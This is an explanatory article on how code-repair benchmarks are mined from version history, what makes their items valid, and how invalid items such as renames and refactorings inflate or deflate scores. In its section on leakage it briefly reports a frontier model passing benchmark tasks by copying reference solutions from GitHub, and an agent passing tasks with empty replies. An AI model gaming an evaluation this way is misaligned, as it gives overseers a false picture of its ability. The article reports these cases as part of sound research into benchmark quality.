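# Trivial edits, mislabelled repairs and unchanged pairs in code benchmarks mined from version history

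## How a benchmark is built from a project's commit history

Researchers use code benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with known answers, to measure how well a model writes or repairs software. Engineers can write the problems by hand, or a script can collect them from existing software. Open-source projects keep a public record of every change to their code, and many of those changes are repairs. For each repair, the script takes the code just before the change as the problem and the code just after it as the answer. These two versions form a before/after pair, and a benchmark built from such pairs is called a mined benchmark.

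The method works only if a change that developers described as a repair really is one, and if the fragment the script extracts from it contains the repair. These conditions do not always hold. Some items only rename a variable, others repair only part of the bug, and in a few the problem and the answer are identical.

### One bug fix, from complaint to commit

Imagine an online shop that promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer orders goods for exactly 50 euros and the shop still charges 5 euros for delivery. The customer reports this in the project's public list of bugs and requests, where each entry is an issue with its own number, say 212. A developer traces the fault to a short Java method:

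```java
public int deliveryFee(int orderTotal) {
    if (orderTotal > 50) {
        return 0;
    }
    return 5;
}
```

The comparison leaves out 50 itself, so the developer corrects it:

```java
public int deliveryFee(int orderTotal) {
    if (orderTotal >= 50) {
        return 0;
    }
    return 5;
}
```

The developer then records the change as a commit, which is a saved state of the project's files together with an author, a date and a short description. The description is the commit message, and here it reads "Fix bug in delivery fee (closes #212)". Version control software can compare two saved states and print only the lines that differ, and this printout is a diff:

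```diff
-    if (orderTotal > 50) {
+    if (orderTotal >= 50) {
```

On hosting sites such as GitHub, developers often open a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared code, which colleagues can review before the merge. A careful developer also adds a test, a few lines of code that call the method with an order of 50 and raise an error unless the fee is 0. This test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, whereas a test with an order of 80 passes on both. A project's tests together make up its test suite.

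### The mining pipeline

For *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018) mined Java repairs on a very large scale. They used them to train a neural network, of a kind then common in machine translation, to turn buggy methods into fixed ones. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) later adopted the data for the code repair task in *CodeXGLUE*, a suite of ten tasks for code models.

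The first step is to choose repositories, the project archives that hold the code and its history. Tufano and colleagues downloaded the record of every public event on GitHub between March 2011 and October 2017, which covered about two million projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from only 12 popular Python projects, reasoning that popular projects tend to be better maintained and have better tests.

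The next step is to select commits. Tufano and colleagues used only the commit message, which had to contain "fix" or "solve" and also "bug", "issue", "problem" or "error". The delivery commit qualifies because its message contains "fix" and "bug". If the developer had written "Correct fee at the threshold", the rule would have missed the same change. The rule returned 10,056,052 commits. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 384 and judged 97.6 percent to be real bug fixes. Tufano, Watson and colleagues noted in *Learning How to Mutate Source Code from Bug-Fixes* (2018) that most of the exceptions were partial fixes. The researchers then dropped commits without Java files, files that the commit had created, and commits that touched more than five Java files, since they wanted focused repairs. This left 787,178 commits.

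An alternative to keywords is to use links between commits and issues. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) accepted a commit as a candidate if its message cited a number from the project's bug tracker, or if the tracker cited the commit. A link is better evidence than a keyword, but it still depends on what the developers consider a bug. Just and colleagues found new features and documentation corrections that developers had filed as bug fixes.

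A commit can touch several files, so the miner has to split it into smaller units. Tufano and colleagues used single methods, because whole files seemed too large to learn from and individual lines gave too little context. A tool called GumTree parsed both versions of each file into a syntax tree, a diagram of the code's grammatical structure, and listed the edits that turn one tree into the other. Every method with at least one edit became a pair. The researchers excluded methods that the commit had created or deleted, as well as all changes outside methods. This produced about 2.3 million pairs, nearly three per commit, and they treated each as an independent bug fix. However, the 97.6 percent accuracy figure above applies to commits, not to individual methods. If a developer repairs one method and tidies up two others in the same commit, all three enter the data as repairs.

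The fourth step is normalisation. Programmers invent names freely, so raw code has an enormous vocabulary, which the networks of 2018 could not handle well. Tufano and colleagues removed comments and annotations and replaced names and values with numbered placeholders, starting with the buggy version and using the same numbers again for the fixed one. They made an exception for 272 very frequent names and values, such as `i`, `size`, 0 and 1, which they called idioms and left alone. The vocabulary shrank to about 430 words. If neither 50 nor 5 is among the idioms, the buggy delivery method comes out as follows:

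```
public int METHOD_1 ( int VAR_1 ) { if ( VAR_1 > INT_1 ) { return 0 ; } return INT_2 ; }
```

The fixed version differs only in having `>=` in place of `>`. To turn the network's output back into real code, one looks up each placeholder in a list compiled from the buggy method. A name that first appears in the fix is not in that list, so the data favour repairs that rearrange what the method already contains or add one of the idioms.

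Tufano and colleagues then removed pairs that their parser could not read, pairs whose two sides were identical after normalisation, and pairs with more than 100 edits. They also limited length, counted in tokens, which are the separate words, numbers and symbols of the code. They put methods of up to 50 tokens in a "small" set and methods of 51 to 100 tokens in a "medium" set, and discarded anything longer. The delivery method has 23 tokens and would count as small. The final small set held 58,350 pairs and the medium set 65,455, together about 5 percent of the 2.3 million. The dataset therefore represents short methods with modest edits and is weak evidence about repairs in general.

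Finally, the miner splits the data. Tufano and colleagues first removed duplicate pairs, comparing them in normalised form, so that no test pair would also appear in the training data. They then randomly assigned 80 percent of the pairs to training, 10 percent to validation (used to tune settings) and 10 percent to testing. The two test sets contain 5,835 and 6,545 pairs.

### Items that run

Each item in the Java dataset is two strings of text. The dataset doesn't include the project around the method, so the code can't be run. The researchers did not check whether the network's repairs compiled, because they would have had to download the exact state of thousands of projects and deal with many different build systems.

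In an executable benchmark, the older of the two designs, each item is a whole project with its tests. The first release of Defects4J contained 357 bugs from five Java programs, and each bug had to meet three conditions: the fix changed source code, at least one test failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed version, and the two versions differed only by the fix. A script handled most of the second condition. It deleted tests that failed even on the fixed version, since most versions had some, and ran the rest on the faulty version. For the third condition, Just and colleagues read every diff by hand and removed unrelated features and refactorings, which are changes to the structure of code that are meant to preserve its behaviour. They created the faulty version by putting only the bug back into the fixed code, so the "before" in a Defects4J item may be a program that never existed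 in the project's history.

SWE-bench applied the executable design to bulk mining. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from their 12 projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and retained a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing (a fail-to-pass test), which left 2,294 items. The model receives the issue text and the complete codebase, on average 438,000 lines, and has to produce a patch, a set of edits in diff form. The developers' own change serves as the reference patch and edits about 33 lines on average. The model does not see the tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) makes clear.

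Requiring that the code can be run limits the size of a benchmark. *RunBugRun* (Prenner and Robbes, 2023) lists executable collections of between 40 and about 4,000 bugs, and text-only collections of between 58,000 and 9 million. Its own dataset has 450,000 bugs with tests, but they come from short programming contest entries, which are easy to build and run, rather than from the history of real projects.

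### Three ways to score an answer

For text pairs, the strictest score is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals the reference token for token. It takes very little compute, but it penalises correct alternatives. Order totals in the delivery example are whole numbers, so `orderTotal > 49` repairs the bug as well as the reference, `orderTotal >= 50`, but scores zero.

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, gives partial credit for short runs of tokens that the answer shares with the reference. Since a repair usually changes little of a method, an answer identical to the buggy code can still score high.

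Executable items allow a third method: applying the model's patch and running the tests. In SWE-bench, the patch must pass both the fail-to-pass tests and the pass-to-pass tests, which succeeded before the change and check that the patch hasn't broken other functions. The median item has 51 pass-to-pass tests. `orderTotal > 49` gets full marks under this method. A patch can pass the tests and still be incorrect, as Prenner and Robbes also point out. For example, if the only tests use orders of 50 and 80, they will accept a patch that wrongly charges for delivery on an order of 55.

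Scores from different designs are not comparable, and even within one design they depend a good deal on the rules. The network of Tufano and colleagues matched the developers' fix for 9 percent of the small methods when it had one attempt, and for 50 percent when it had 50 attempts, of which only one had to match. Three years later, CodeBERT, the best model in the test by Lu and colleagues, reached 16 percent on the small set and 5 percent on the medium set. On SWE-bench in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the issues.

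### Why researchers mine, and what replaced the older datasets

Tufano and colleagues mined commit histories because they needed a large amount of training data. In *An Empirical Investigation into Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, a shorter first account of the project, Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018) called hand-curated collections such as Defects4J useful but far too small. Just and colleagues wanted real faults, because research on testing had long relied on artificial ones that researchers planted in working programs, and these may differ from the faults developers introduce by accident. Mining can also save human labour. The SWE-bench pipeline needs little of it, so its makers can keep adding issues that are more recent than a model's training data.

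The text-only datasets are now mostly of historical interest for judging the strongest models. In *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025) counted 273 benchmarks since 2014 and found that repair and maintenance was the dominant category at first, but its share fell steadily as that of code generation grew. SWE-bench and its descendants became the main benchmarks for repairs in real projects. *SWE-bench Verified*, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 items that passed review from a pool of 1,699, with three software engineers reviewing each item. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended the design from Python to seven other widely used languages and contains 1,632 human-checked items.

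Human review did not remove every faulty test from the Verified set. By February 2026 the best score on it had risen to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set, partly because models had seen some of the answers in training and partly because of faulty tests. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

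Some benchmark makers have since stopped mining problems from commit history, though they still set them in real projects. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. That is a small set, but the tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench, with a median reference solution of 471 changed lines. Before release, each task's grader had to score the reference solution 1.0 and both the untouched project and a change with no effect 0. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 67.3 percent, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra, at 63.7 percent, is not statistically significant.

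## What makes an item valid, and how an invalid item changes a score

A benchmark score records how a model did on a fixed set of items, but most readers take it as a measure of ability. If a model passes 60 percent of the items in a repair benchmark, they conclude that it is fairly good at repairing software. Whether the score supports that conclusion is a question of construct validity, a concept psychologists developed for psychological tests in the 1950s.

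### From construct validity to construction validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show in their test results. In one of their illustrations, a test score correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the score to predict sweating needs no interpretation. But once someone presents the test as a measure of anxiety, the investigator has to find evidence that distinguishes anxiety from rival explanations, such as academic ambition.

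The ability to repair code is a construct in the same sense, because nobody can observe it directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for language model benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The paper reviews 445 benchmarks and reports that 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

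Some of that evidence is correlational. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classical requirements, using mathematics as its example. Different benchmarks for one ability should give scores that agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). But correlations can miss a faulty mining procedure. If two repair benchmarks both contain many items whose answer equals the input, a model that tends to leave code alone will do well on both, and the scores will agree for a reason unrelated to repair.

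*The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, gives a stricter definition that handles this case better. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. When the input and the answer are the same, skill at repair does not cause a model to succeed.

Construction validity is the part of construct validity that depends on how the items were built, specifically on whether each one is an instance of the named task. It is similar to but narrower than what Cronbach and Meehl called content validity, which requires the items to be a sample from the universe that interests the investigator. A benchmark of a thousand genuine threshold errors like the one in the delivery example would have perfect construction validity but would be poor evidence about repair in general. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*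 (1995), called this lack of variety construct underrepresentation. Variety can't make up for items that are not repairs, and Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated datasets.

### Conditions for a valid repair item

An item is a valid test of bug repair if it meets four conditions:

1. The fault is present in the code before the commit.
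2. The fault is absent from the code after the commit.
3. The recorded change is what removes the fault.
4. The grader accepts all correct solutions and no others.

Judging whether code contains a fault, and whether a commit has removed it, requires a standard of correct behaviour that is independent of the code. In the delivery example, that standard is the shop's promise of free delivery from 50 euros. Without the promise, `>` and `>=` are just two pricing policies. If the shop's mobile app contains a second copy of the comparison and the promise covers both the app and the website, a commit that corrects only the website has not removed the fault.

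Even when a bug is real and the developers fixed it, the change linked to it may not contain the fix or may not isolate it. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, traced the fixes for bugs in servers that connect language models to outside tools. In two cases, the pull request linked to a bug report did not contain the fix, and the discussion pointed to a different commit that did. Of the 221 fixes they verified, 24 were too large, too diffuse or too mixed in purpose to isolate one specific repair. Just and colleagues explain that if the fixed version also contains a new feature, a test written for that version may fail on the old one only because the feature is missing.

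The condition on the grader is an ideal that no finite set of tests can guarantee. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of SWE-Bench Pro, adopts it almost word for word: every solution that satisfies the instruction should pass and every other solution should fail. Exact match with the developers' patch clearly falls short. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed from the developers' text, some of them by editing a different place. Tests come closer, but they let some incomplete fixes through. They can also reject a correct fix, because a fail-to-pass test may depend on a message that only the reference patch prints.

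*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses two broader conditions for benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success, which corresponds to the condition on the grader. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. This requires more than a real bug and a real fix, because it also rules out tasks that an agent can solve by a shortcut instead of a genuine repair.

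### Hard cases

A developer's label is not enough to establish that an item is valid. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects and sorted them by written rules. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8 percent were something else, including improvements (9.0 percent), feature requests (3.9 percent) and refactorings (2.8 percent).

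A change intended as a refactoring can also remove a bug. Suppose a shop calculates the delivery fee in two places, wrongly using `>` on the basket page and correctly using `>=` at checkout. A developer who only wants to remove the repetition makes both pages use the checkout version, with the commit message "Remove duplicate code". This fixes the bug. The change is not strictly a refactoring, because it alters behaviour, but with a suitable test the item is a valid repair even though the developer didn't intend one. Under exact match the same item would be invalid, because the reference answer restructures the code and a model that corrected only the wrong character would score zero.

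A feature request filed as a bug is harder to catch. Developers of the search library Lucene filed one report as a bug, but the discussion and the patch showed that they had to build a new versioning mechanism, so Herzig and colleagues reclassified it. The old code had no fault. Running the code would not reveal this, because a test for a new feature fails before the change and passes after it, just as a test for a repair does. Someone has to read the report and decide what the program was supposed to do. When a second researcher independently reclassified 3,093 reports that the first considered misfiled, the two disagreed on 340.

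The third case is a fix that changes only speed. Herzig and colleagues counted an endless loop as a bug but a slow algorithm as an improvement. This is a sensible default, but a project can make slowness a bug by promising a certain speed. If the shop guarantees a delivery quote within two seconds, a quote that takes ten is a fault. The grader then has to measure time under controlled conditions, because ordinary tests compare outputs and the fix doesn't change them. An executable benchmark that requires a fail-to-pass test would therefore drop the item. A text-only benchmark would keep it if the commit message contained the right keywords.

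Whether an item is valid depends on the task that the benchmark names. The Lucene report is not a valid item for bug repair, but it could be one for resolving issues, which is how SWE-bench describes its task. A commit that only renames a variable is useless as a repair item but valid in a refactoring benchmark, where behaviour is supposed to stay the same. Messick wrote that validity in general belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test itself. A set of before/after pairs might therefore support the claim that a model predicts what developers will edit, but not the claim that it repairs bugs. In that case, renaming the task may be better than deleting the items.

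### Contamination, leakage and duplicates

An item can meet all four conditions and still produce a misleading score if the model was pre-trained on it. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define contamination as the inadvertent mixing of benchmark items into the data used to pre-train a model. Contamination depends on the model, so the same item may be a fair test of another model with different training data, whereas a construction error is present whichever model is tested.

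An item can contain a construction error and also be contaminated. HumanEval, a popular set of hand-written Python problems, includes a task on finding the median of a list. The problem text gives the median of -10, 4, 6, 1000, 10 and 20 as 15, but it is 8. Koohestani and colleagues put the question to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and also got 15, which suggests contamination. Correcting the text would fix the construction error, but it wouldn't remove the old version from the model's training data.

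Solution leakage means that the model can find the answer while working on an item. In SWE-Bench Pro, one instruction told the agent which error-handling block to change in which function, and Dan and colleagues replaced it with a description of the required behaviour. Answers can also leak through the network. A frontier model solved 351 tasks by copying reference solutions word for word from GitHub, and it still solved only 237 of them after the researchers blocked the site. Tasks that leak their answers may still be based on real bugs. Dan and colleagues fixed and kept 18 of the 22 tasks whose main defect was a leaking instruction, but no rewording could turn a pure rename into a bug fix.

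Duplicates distort a score by counting one problem several times. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) distinguishes copies within the training set, copies within the test set, and copies that appear in both, which reward memorization. In ten code datasets, the share of duplicates ranged from 4.7 to 68.7 percent. Each copy may be a valid item in itself, and repetition is sometimes realistic, for instance when a tool has to decipher programs full of copied libraries.

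These problems require different checks. Construction errors can be found by examining the item and its project, leakage by examining everything the model can read during the test, and duplicates by comparing items with each other. Contamination is the hardest for outsiders to establish because developers often do not publish their training data.

### The inflation formula

How much do invalid items change a score? Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's items is invalid. The valid items then make up a share of 1 − *e*. If the benchmark score is the average of the item scores, each group contributes its own average in proportion to its size:

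score = (1 − *e*) × valid score + *e* × invalid score

The valid score is what the benchmark was supposed to report. Subtracting it from both sides gives the inflation:

inflation = *e* × (invalid score − valid score)

The same arithmetic appears in work on related problems. Allamanis splits a measured average into an unbiased part and a part due to duplicates, weighted by the share of duplicates. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain from contamination as a model's score on all items minus its score on the clean items.

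If 15 percent of a benchmark's items are invalid, and a model succeeds on 20 percent of the valid items and 80 percent of the invalid ones, the valid items contribute 0.85 × 20 = 17 points and the invalid items 0.15 × 80 = 12 points. The published score is then 29 percent, which is 9 points, or 45 percent, higher than the model's score on valid items alone.

A few invalid items barely change a score even if every model passes them, and a large share doesn't change it at all if models find them exactly as hard as the valid ones. Contamination is an example of the second case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52 percent of the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions was contaminated, with virtually no effect on performance.

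Audits often estimate *e* without reporting a separate score for the invalid items. The formula still limits the valid score, because the score on invalid items must lie between 0 and 100 percent. With a published score of 29 percent and 15 percent invalid items, the valid score is at least (29 − 15) / 0.85 = 16.5 percent and at most 29 / 0.85 = 34.1 percent. This range is wide and extends above 29 percent, so the benchmark may understate the model's performance.

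The formula for "inflation" gives the exact change in the score when the invalid items are removed. It does not give what the model would have scored if someone had turned those items into proper repairs, because the two groups of items it compares may also differ in length, difficulty or project. Singh and colleagues likewise describe comparisons of this kind as correlational.

### How a ranking can reverse

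If every model had the same score on the invalid items, the order of the models would not change. The gaps between them would merely shrink by the factor 1 − *e*, so that with 20 percent invalid items a true lead of 5 points would appear as 4. Rankings are at risk when models differ in how they handle the invalid items. In the following example, a fifth of the items is invalid:

| | Valid items (80%) | Invalid items (20%) | Benchmark score |
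|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 80% | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32% |
| Model B | 25% | 30% | 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 30 = 26% |

Model B repairs more bugs, yet model A leads by 6 points. This could happen under exact match if the invalid items were identical pairs and A often returned its input unchanged. A's 50-point lead on the invalid items adds 10 points to its overall score relative to B's, and B's 5-point lead on the valid items offsets 4 of them. The two models would tie at *e* = 5/55, or about 9 percent, and A would lead at any larger share of invalid items.

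τ-bench, which tests customer service agents rather than code repair, has a similar problem. It contains some requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed these tasks. It scored 38 percent, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o.

Invalid items do not usually reverse the ranking of models, however. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets for images, text and sound. In the two image sets examined more closely, removing or correcting the errors did not change the ranking. But in ImageNet, a 6 percent increase in the share of mislabelled images would have been enough for ResNet-18 to beat the larger ResNet-50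 on corrected labels, while the original labels still favoured ResNet-50. Such a reversal requires label errors to favour some models over others, and larger networks reproduced the systematic errors more faithfully.

### When invalid items lower a score

The formula's result is negative when a model does worse on the invalid items than on the valid ones. If 15 percent of the items have tests that no correct solution can pass, a model that solves 60 percent of the valid items scores 0.85 × 60 = 51 percent, a loss of 9 points. Messick's terms for the two directions are construct-irrelevant easiness, which raises scores, and construct-irrelevant difficulty, which lowers them.

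In text-only benchmarks, an arbitrary new variable name can make a correct solution fail, because exact match requires a name the model cannot guess. In executable benchmarks, the cause is usually the grading. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The main defect in 403 of these was of a kind that makes correct solutions fail, and in only 56 was it of a kind that makes a task too easy or lets an incomplete solution pass. The imbalance is smaller than it looks, since 223 of the 403 needed only changes to their grading files, but it is a reason not to assume that cleaning a benchmark will always reduce scores.

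The direction of the score error can also change as models improve. Suppose models pass 80 percent of the invalid items regardless of skill. With *e* at 15 percent, a model with a valid score of 20 percent gains 9 points, while a model with a valid score of 95 percent loses a little over 2. Invalid items therefore account for much of the failure that remains near the top of a benchmark.

Invalid items can also raise and lower a score by equal amounts. If a tenth of the items are impossible and every model passes another tenth, a model that solves half of the valid items scores 50 percent with or without those two groups. An average that stays the same after cleaning therefore does not prove that the original items were all valid.

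The formula works for any score that is an average over items, including exact match, the share of issues resolved, and measures that allow several attempts per item. It does not hold for corpus-level BLEU, which pools the matching runs of tokens from all answers and so gives long items more weight than short ones. If 5 of 10 runs match in a short answer and all 90 match in a long one, the average of the two items is 75 percent, but the pooled figure is 95 percent. BLEU then combines the pooled figures for runs of different lengths by multiplication and applies a penalty for short output, so the result is not a weighted sum of the scores for valid and invalid items. To measure inflation in a BLEU score, one has to recalculate BLEU on the valid items alone.

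## Renames, refactorings and other edits that change no behaviour

A trivial edit does not change the program's relevant behaviour. It may make the code much easier to read, but it cannot repair a bug, so an item with only trivial edits is invalid in a repair benchmark. Some kinds of trivial edit look just like repairs in a diff.

### Kinds of trivial edit

The simplest edits change only formatting. In Java, spaces between tokens have no effect on how the program runs:

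```diff
-    if (orderTotal>=50) return 0;
+    if (orderTotal >= 50) return 0;
```

Whitespace matters more in Python because indentation determines which statements belong to a loop or a condition, so shifting a line by four spaces can be a real fix.

Comments and documentation are text for human readers. The shop's developer might correct a comment and leave the code alone:

```diff
-    // Free delivery above 50 euros
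+    // Free delivery from 50 euros
```

Python's documentation strings are a borderline case, because a program can read them while it runs and print them as help text.

A rename gives a variable, method or class a new name:

```diff
-    int t = basket.total();
+    int orderTotal = basket.total();
```

Renaming a variable means changing every later line that uses it, so one rename can alter many lines. Kawrykow and Robillard (2011), in *Non-Essential Changes in Version Histories*, describe a commit to the media-sharing program Azureus in which a developer renamed the class `Constants` to `ConstantsV3`. The commit altered 77 methods and more than 700 lines. Renaming a local variable is nearly always harmless, but renaming a public method can break outside programs that still call it by the old name.

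Structural refactorings reorganise code. Here the developer moves the comparison into a new method, `hasFreeDelivery`:

```diff
-    if (orderTotal >= 50) {
+    if (hasFreeDelivery(orderTotal)) {
```

Refactoring leaves a program's outputs unchanged but may change its other properties. Wang, Li and Tan (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring*, measured 481 refactoring commits and found a significant change in energy consumption in 36 of them. Such a change matters for a repair benchmark only if the project's developers had promised something about energy or speed.

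Developers add debug and log statements to see what a program is doing, and often delete them later:

```diff
-    System.out.println("total: " + orderTotal);
     return 5;
```

In an online shop this line is leftover clutter. In a command-line tool, the printed text may be the whole point of the program.

Changes to message texts affect what users or other developers read:

```diff
-    throw new IllegalArgumentException("Negativ total");
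+    throw new IllegalArgumentException("Negative total");
```

Correcting the spelling in an error message is trivial as long as nothing depends on the exact wording. But an error message can be part of a program's behaviour. Another program may search for the text, and a message that reports a problem with the customer's card when the address is wrong is a bug.

Finally, many projects store their version number in the code and raise it with each release:

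```diff
-    static final String VERSION = "2.3.0";
+    static final String VERSION = "2.3.1";
```

Changing a project's own version string does not affect behaviour unless a server rejects clients with an old number. But a change to the version of a library that the project uses brings in different code, which may be what repairs the bug.

In all these borderline cases, whether the edit counts as a change in behaviour depends on what the project promised its users, and a script can't check that from the diff alone.

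### Why miners collect them

Trivial edits are common. *Why Developers Refactor Source Code* (2021) reports 287,813 refactoring operations of 25 types in the histories of 150 Java projects, an average of about 1,900 per project.

Many edits that change no behaviour also have commit messages that sound like repairs. "Fix naming issue" satisfies the keyword rule of Tufano and colleagues because it contains both "fix" and "issue". Other miners use looser rules that require only one word from a list. One list includes "type", so "Rename type parameter" would qualify.

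Even a commit whose message describes a genuine repair may contain other changes. Developers often tidy code while fixing a bug or adding a feature, a practice known as floss refactoring, according to *A Survey of Refactoring Detection Techniques Based on Change History Analysis* (2018). In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read all 128 issues in the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench and confirmed that none was mainly a request for refactoring, yet 47 of the 128 reference patches (36.7 percent) contained at least one refactoring. Coding agents' patches contained refactorings less often, in 21.4 percent of cases.

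Patches that mix a repair with refactoring do little harm in an executable benchmark, because an agent can leave out the refactoring and still pass the tests. They do more harm when a miner splits commits into methods, as Tufano and colleagues did, because methods that the developer only tidied then count as repairs. Kawrykow and Robillard found that methods with only trivial changes appeared alongside methods with substantive changes in 79 percent of cases.

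Miners prefer edits of one line or one method because they are easy to learn from, but trivial edits are often that small too. Limiting the size of the whole commit removes many trivial edits, since they make up a larger share of the changes in large commits. In the same study, they accounted for 2.6 percent of the modified methods in commits that touched one to three methods, and 14.2 percent in commits that touched 20 or more. Tufano and colleagues' five-file limit would have excluded the Azureus rename, which affected classes in 24 packages.

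### How common they are

The most direct counts for repair data come from Prenner and Robbes (2025), in *Bogus Bugs, Duplicates, and Revealing Comments*. They examined two collections that other researchers had mined with keyword rules: TSSB-3M, with over three million small Python changes, and Megadiff, with over 600,000 Java changes. To find edits to debugging code, they took the changes that affected a single line and searched the added or deleted line for this pattern, ignoring case:

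```
(?<!dia)log(?!in|on|out)|print|debug|warn
```

The pattern accepts any line that contains "print", "debug", "warn" or "log", except where "log" is part of "dialog", "login", "logon" or "logout". It matched 7.7 percent of the single-line items in TSSB-3M and 6.4 percent of those in Megadiff.

This simple pattern wrongly matches `math.log(x)`, which calculates a logarithm, and misses calls to `logInfo`, because "log" is followed by "in". Prenner and Robbes acknowledge the false matches but still regard the percentages as rough lower bounds for all non-functional edits, since they found other kinds when they read items manually. Among 400 items from TSSB-3M, they counted 29 changes to message texts, 10 to web addresses and similar identifiers, 7 to documentation and 5 to version strings.

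Those 51 items are about 13 percent of the 400. Adding the 7.7 percent for debugging code suggests that about a fifth of TSSB-3M may not be functional repairs. This total is probably too high, because some messages may be inside log statements and so be counted twice, and because 39 of the 51 items are message texts or addresses, the kinds most likely to matter to users. A program that contacts a dead address does not work, and correcting the address repairs it. Adding only the documentation and version changes to the 7.7 percent gives about 11 percent. The estimate depends more on how one classifies messages than on the accuracy of the pattern.

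Kawrykow and Robillard studied ordinary development by analysing more than 24,000 commits from seven Java projects, in which developers had modified methods 80,378 times. In 7,211 of these cases (9.0 percent), the method changed only in ways they called non-essential, such as renamed local variables, updated references to something renamed elsewhere, or a redundant `this` keyword. The share ranged from 2.6 percent in Azureus to 15.5 percent in Ant and Spring. They ignored whitespace and comments, and their categories do not include log statements or message texts, so a count of all trivial edits would be higher. They also included every kind of commit, not just those labelled as fixes, so their figures can't be used as error rates for a repair benchmark.

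### Detecting trivial edits without running the code

Formatting edits are the easiest to detect. A parser turns both versions into syntax trees, which omit extra spaces and line breaks, and most comparison tools can ignore comments too. If the two trees are the same, the edit changed only the layout or the comments.

Renames are harder, because they leave the shape of the tree intact but change its labels. Kawrykow and Robillard's tool, DiffCat, handles them in two passes. It first compares the versions and lists everything that appears to have a new name. It then puts the old names back into the new version and compares again. Suppose a developer renames `old` to `newValue` and `val` to `arg`, and also drops the keyword `this`:

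```diff
-    this.old = val;
+    newValue = arg;
```

With the old names restored, the new line reads `old = val;` and only the missing `this` remains. Whether that matters depends on the surrounding code, because in Java `this.old` refers to a field of the object, while plain `old` could refer to a local variable with the same name. DiffCat therefore has to work out what each name refers to, and it must infer some of this because a commit includes only the changed files. When the researchers checked its output by hand, 98.8 percent of the method changes it had labelled non-essential were labelled correctly. But DiffCat recognises only a short list of edits, which does not include moving code into a new method.

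RefactoringMiner compares the syntax trees of two versions of Java code and uses rules to recognise named refactorings, such as "Extract Method" or "Rename Variable". *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) cites an average precision of 99 percent (the share of reported refactorings that are real) and a recall of 94 percent (the share of real refactorings that the tool reports).

These figures are excellent, but they apply only to the types of refactoring the tool is built to detect. In *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?*, Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 100 pairs of Java methods that return the same outputs for the same inputs. Applying the refactorings the tool detected to one method in each pair removed an average of 20.0 percent of the difference between the two. The figure rose to 33.9 percent when they first matched the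 names of methods and parameters and then ran the tool repeatedly, but even then the refactorings accounted for the whole difference in only two pairs.

The researchers then compiled 67 more operations that preserve behaviour and applied them by hand, which raised the average to 77.5 percent. One replaces an inclusive comparison with an exclusive one, for example changing `orderTotal >= 50` to `orderTotal > 49`. Their pairs came from a collection of equivalent methods, not from commits, and successive versions of one method may well be easier to match. Still, RefactoringMiner's failure to find a refactoring is weak evidence that an edit changed behaviour.

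Detecting a refactoring doesn't show that an edit leaves behaviour unchanged either, because the same edit may also contain a fix. Researchers call a refactoring pure if nothing else changed with it. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) describes an impure refactoring as one that developers mix with other modifications at the same place and time. A tangled commit can therefore include a pure refactoring if the fix is in a different place.

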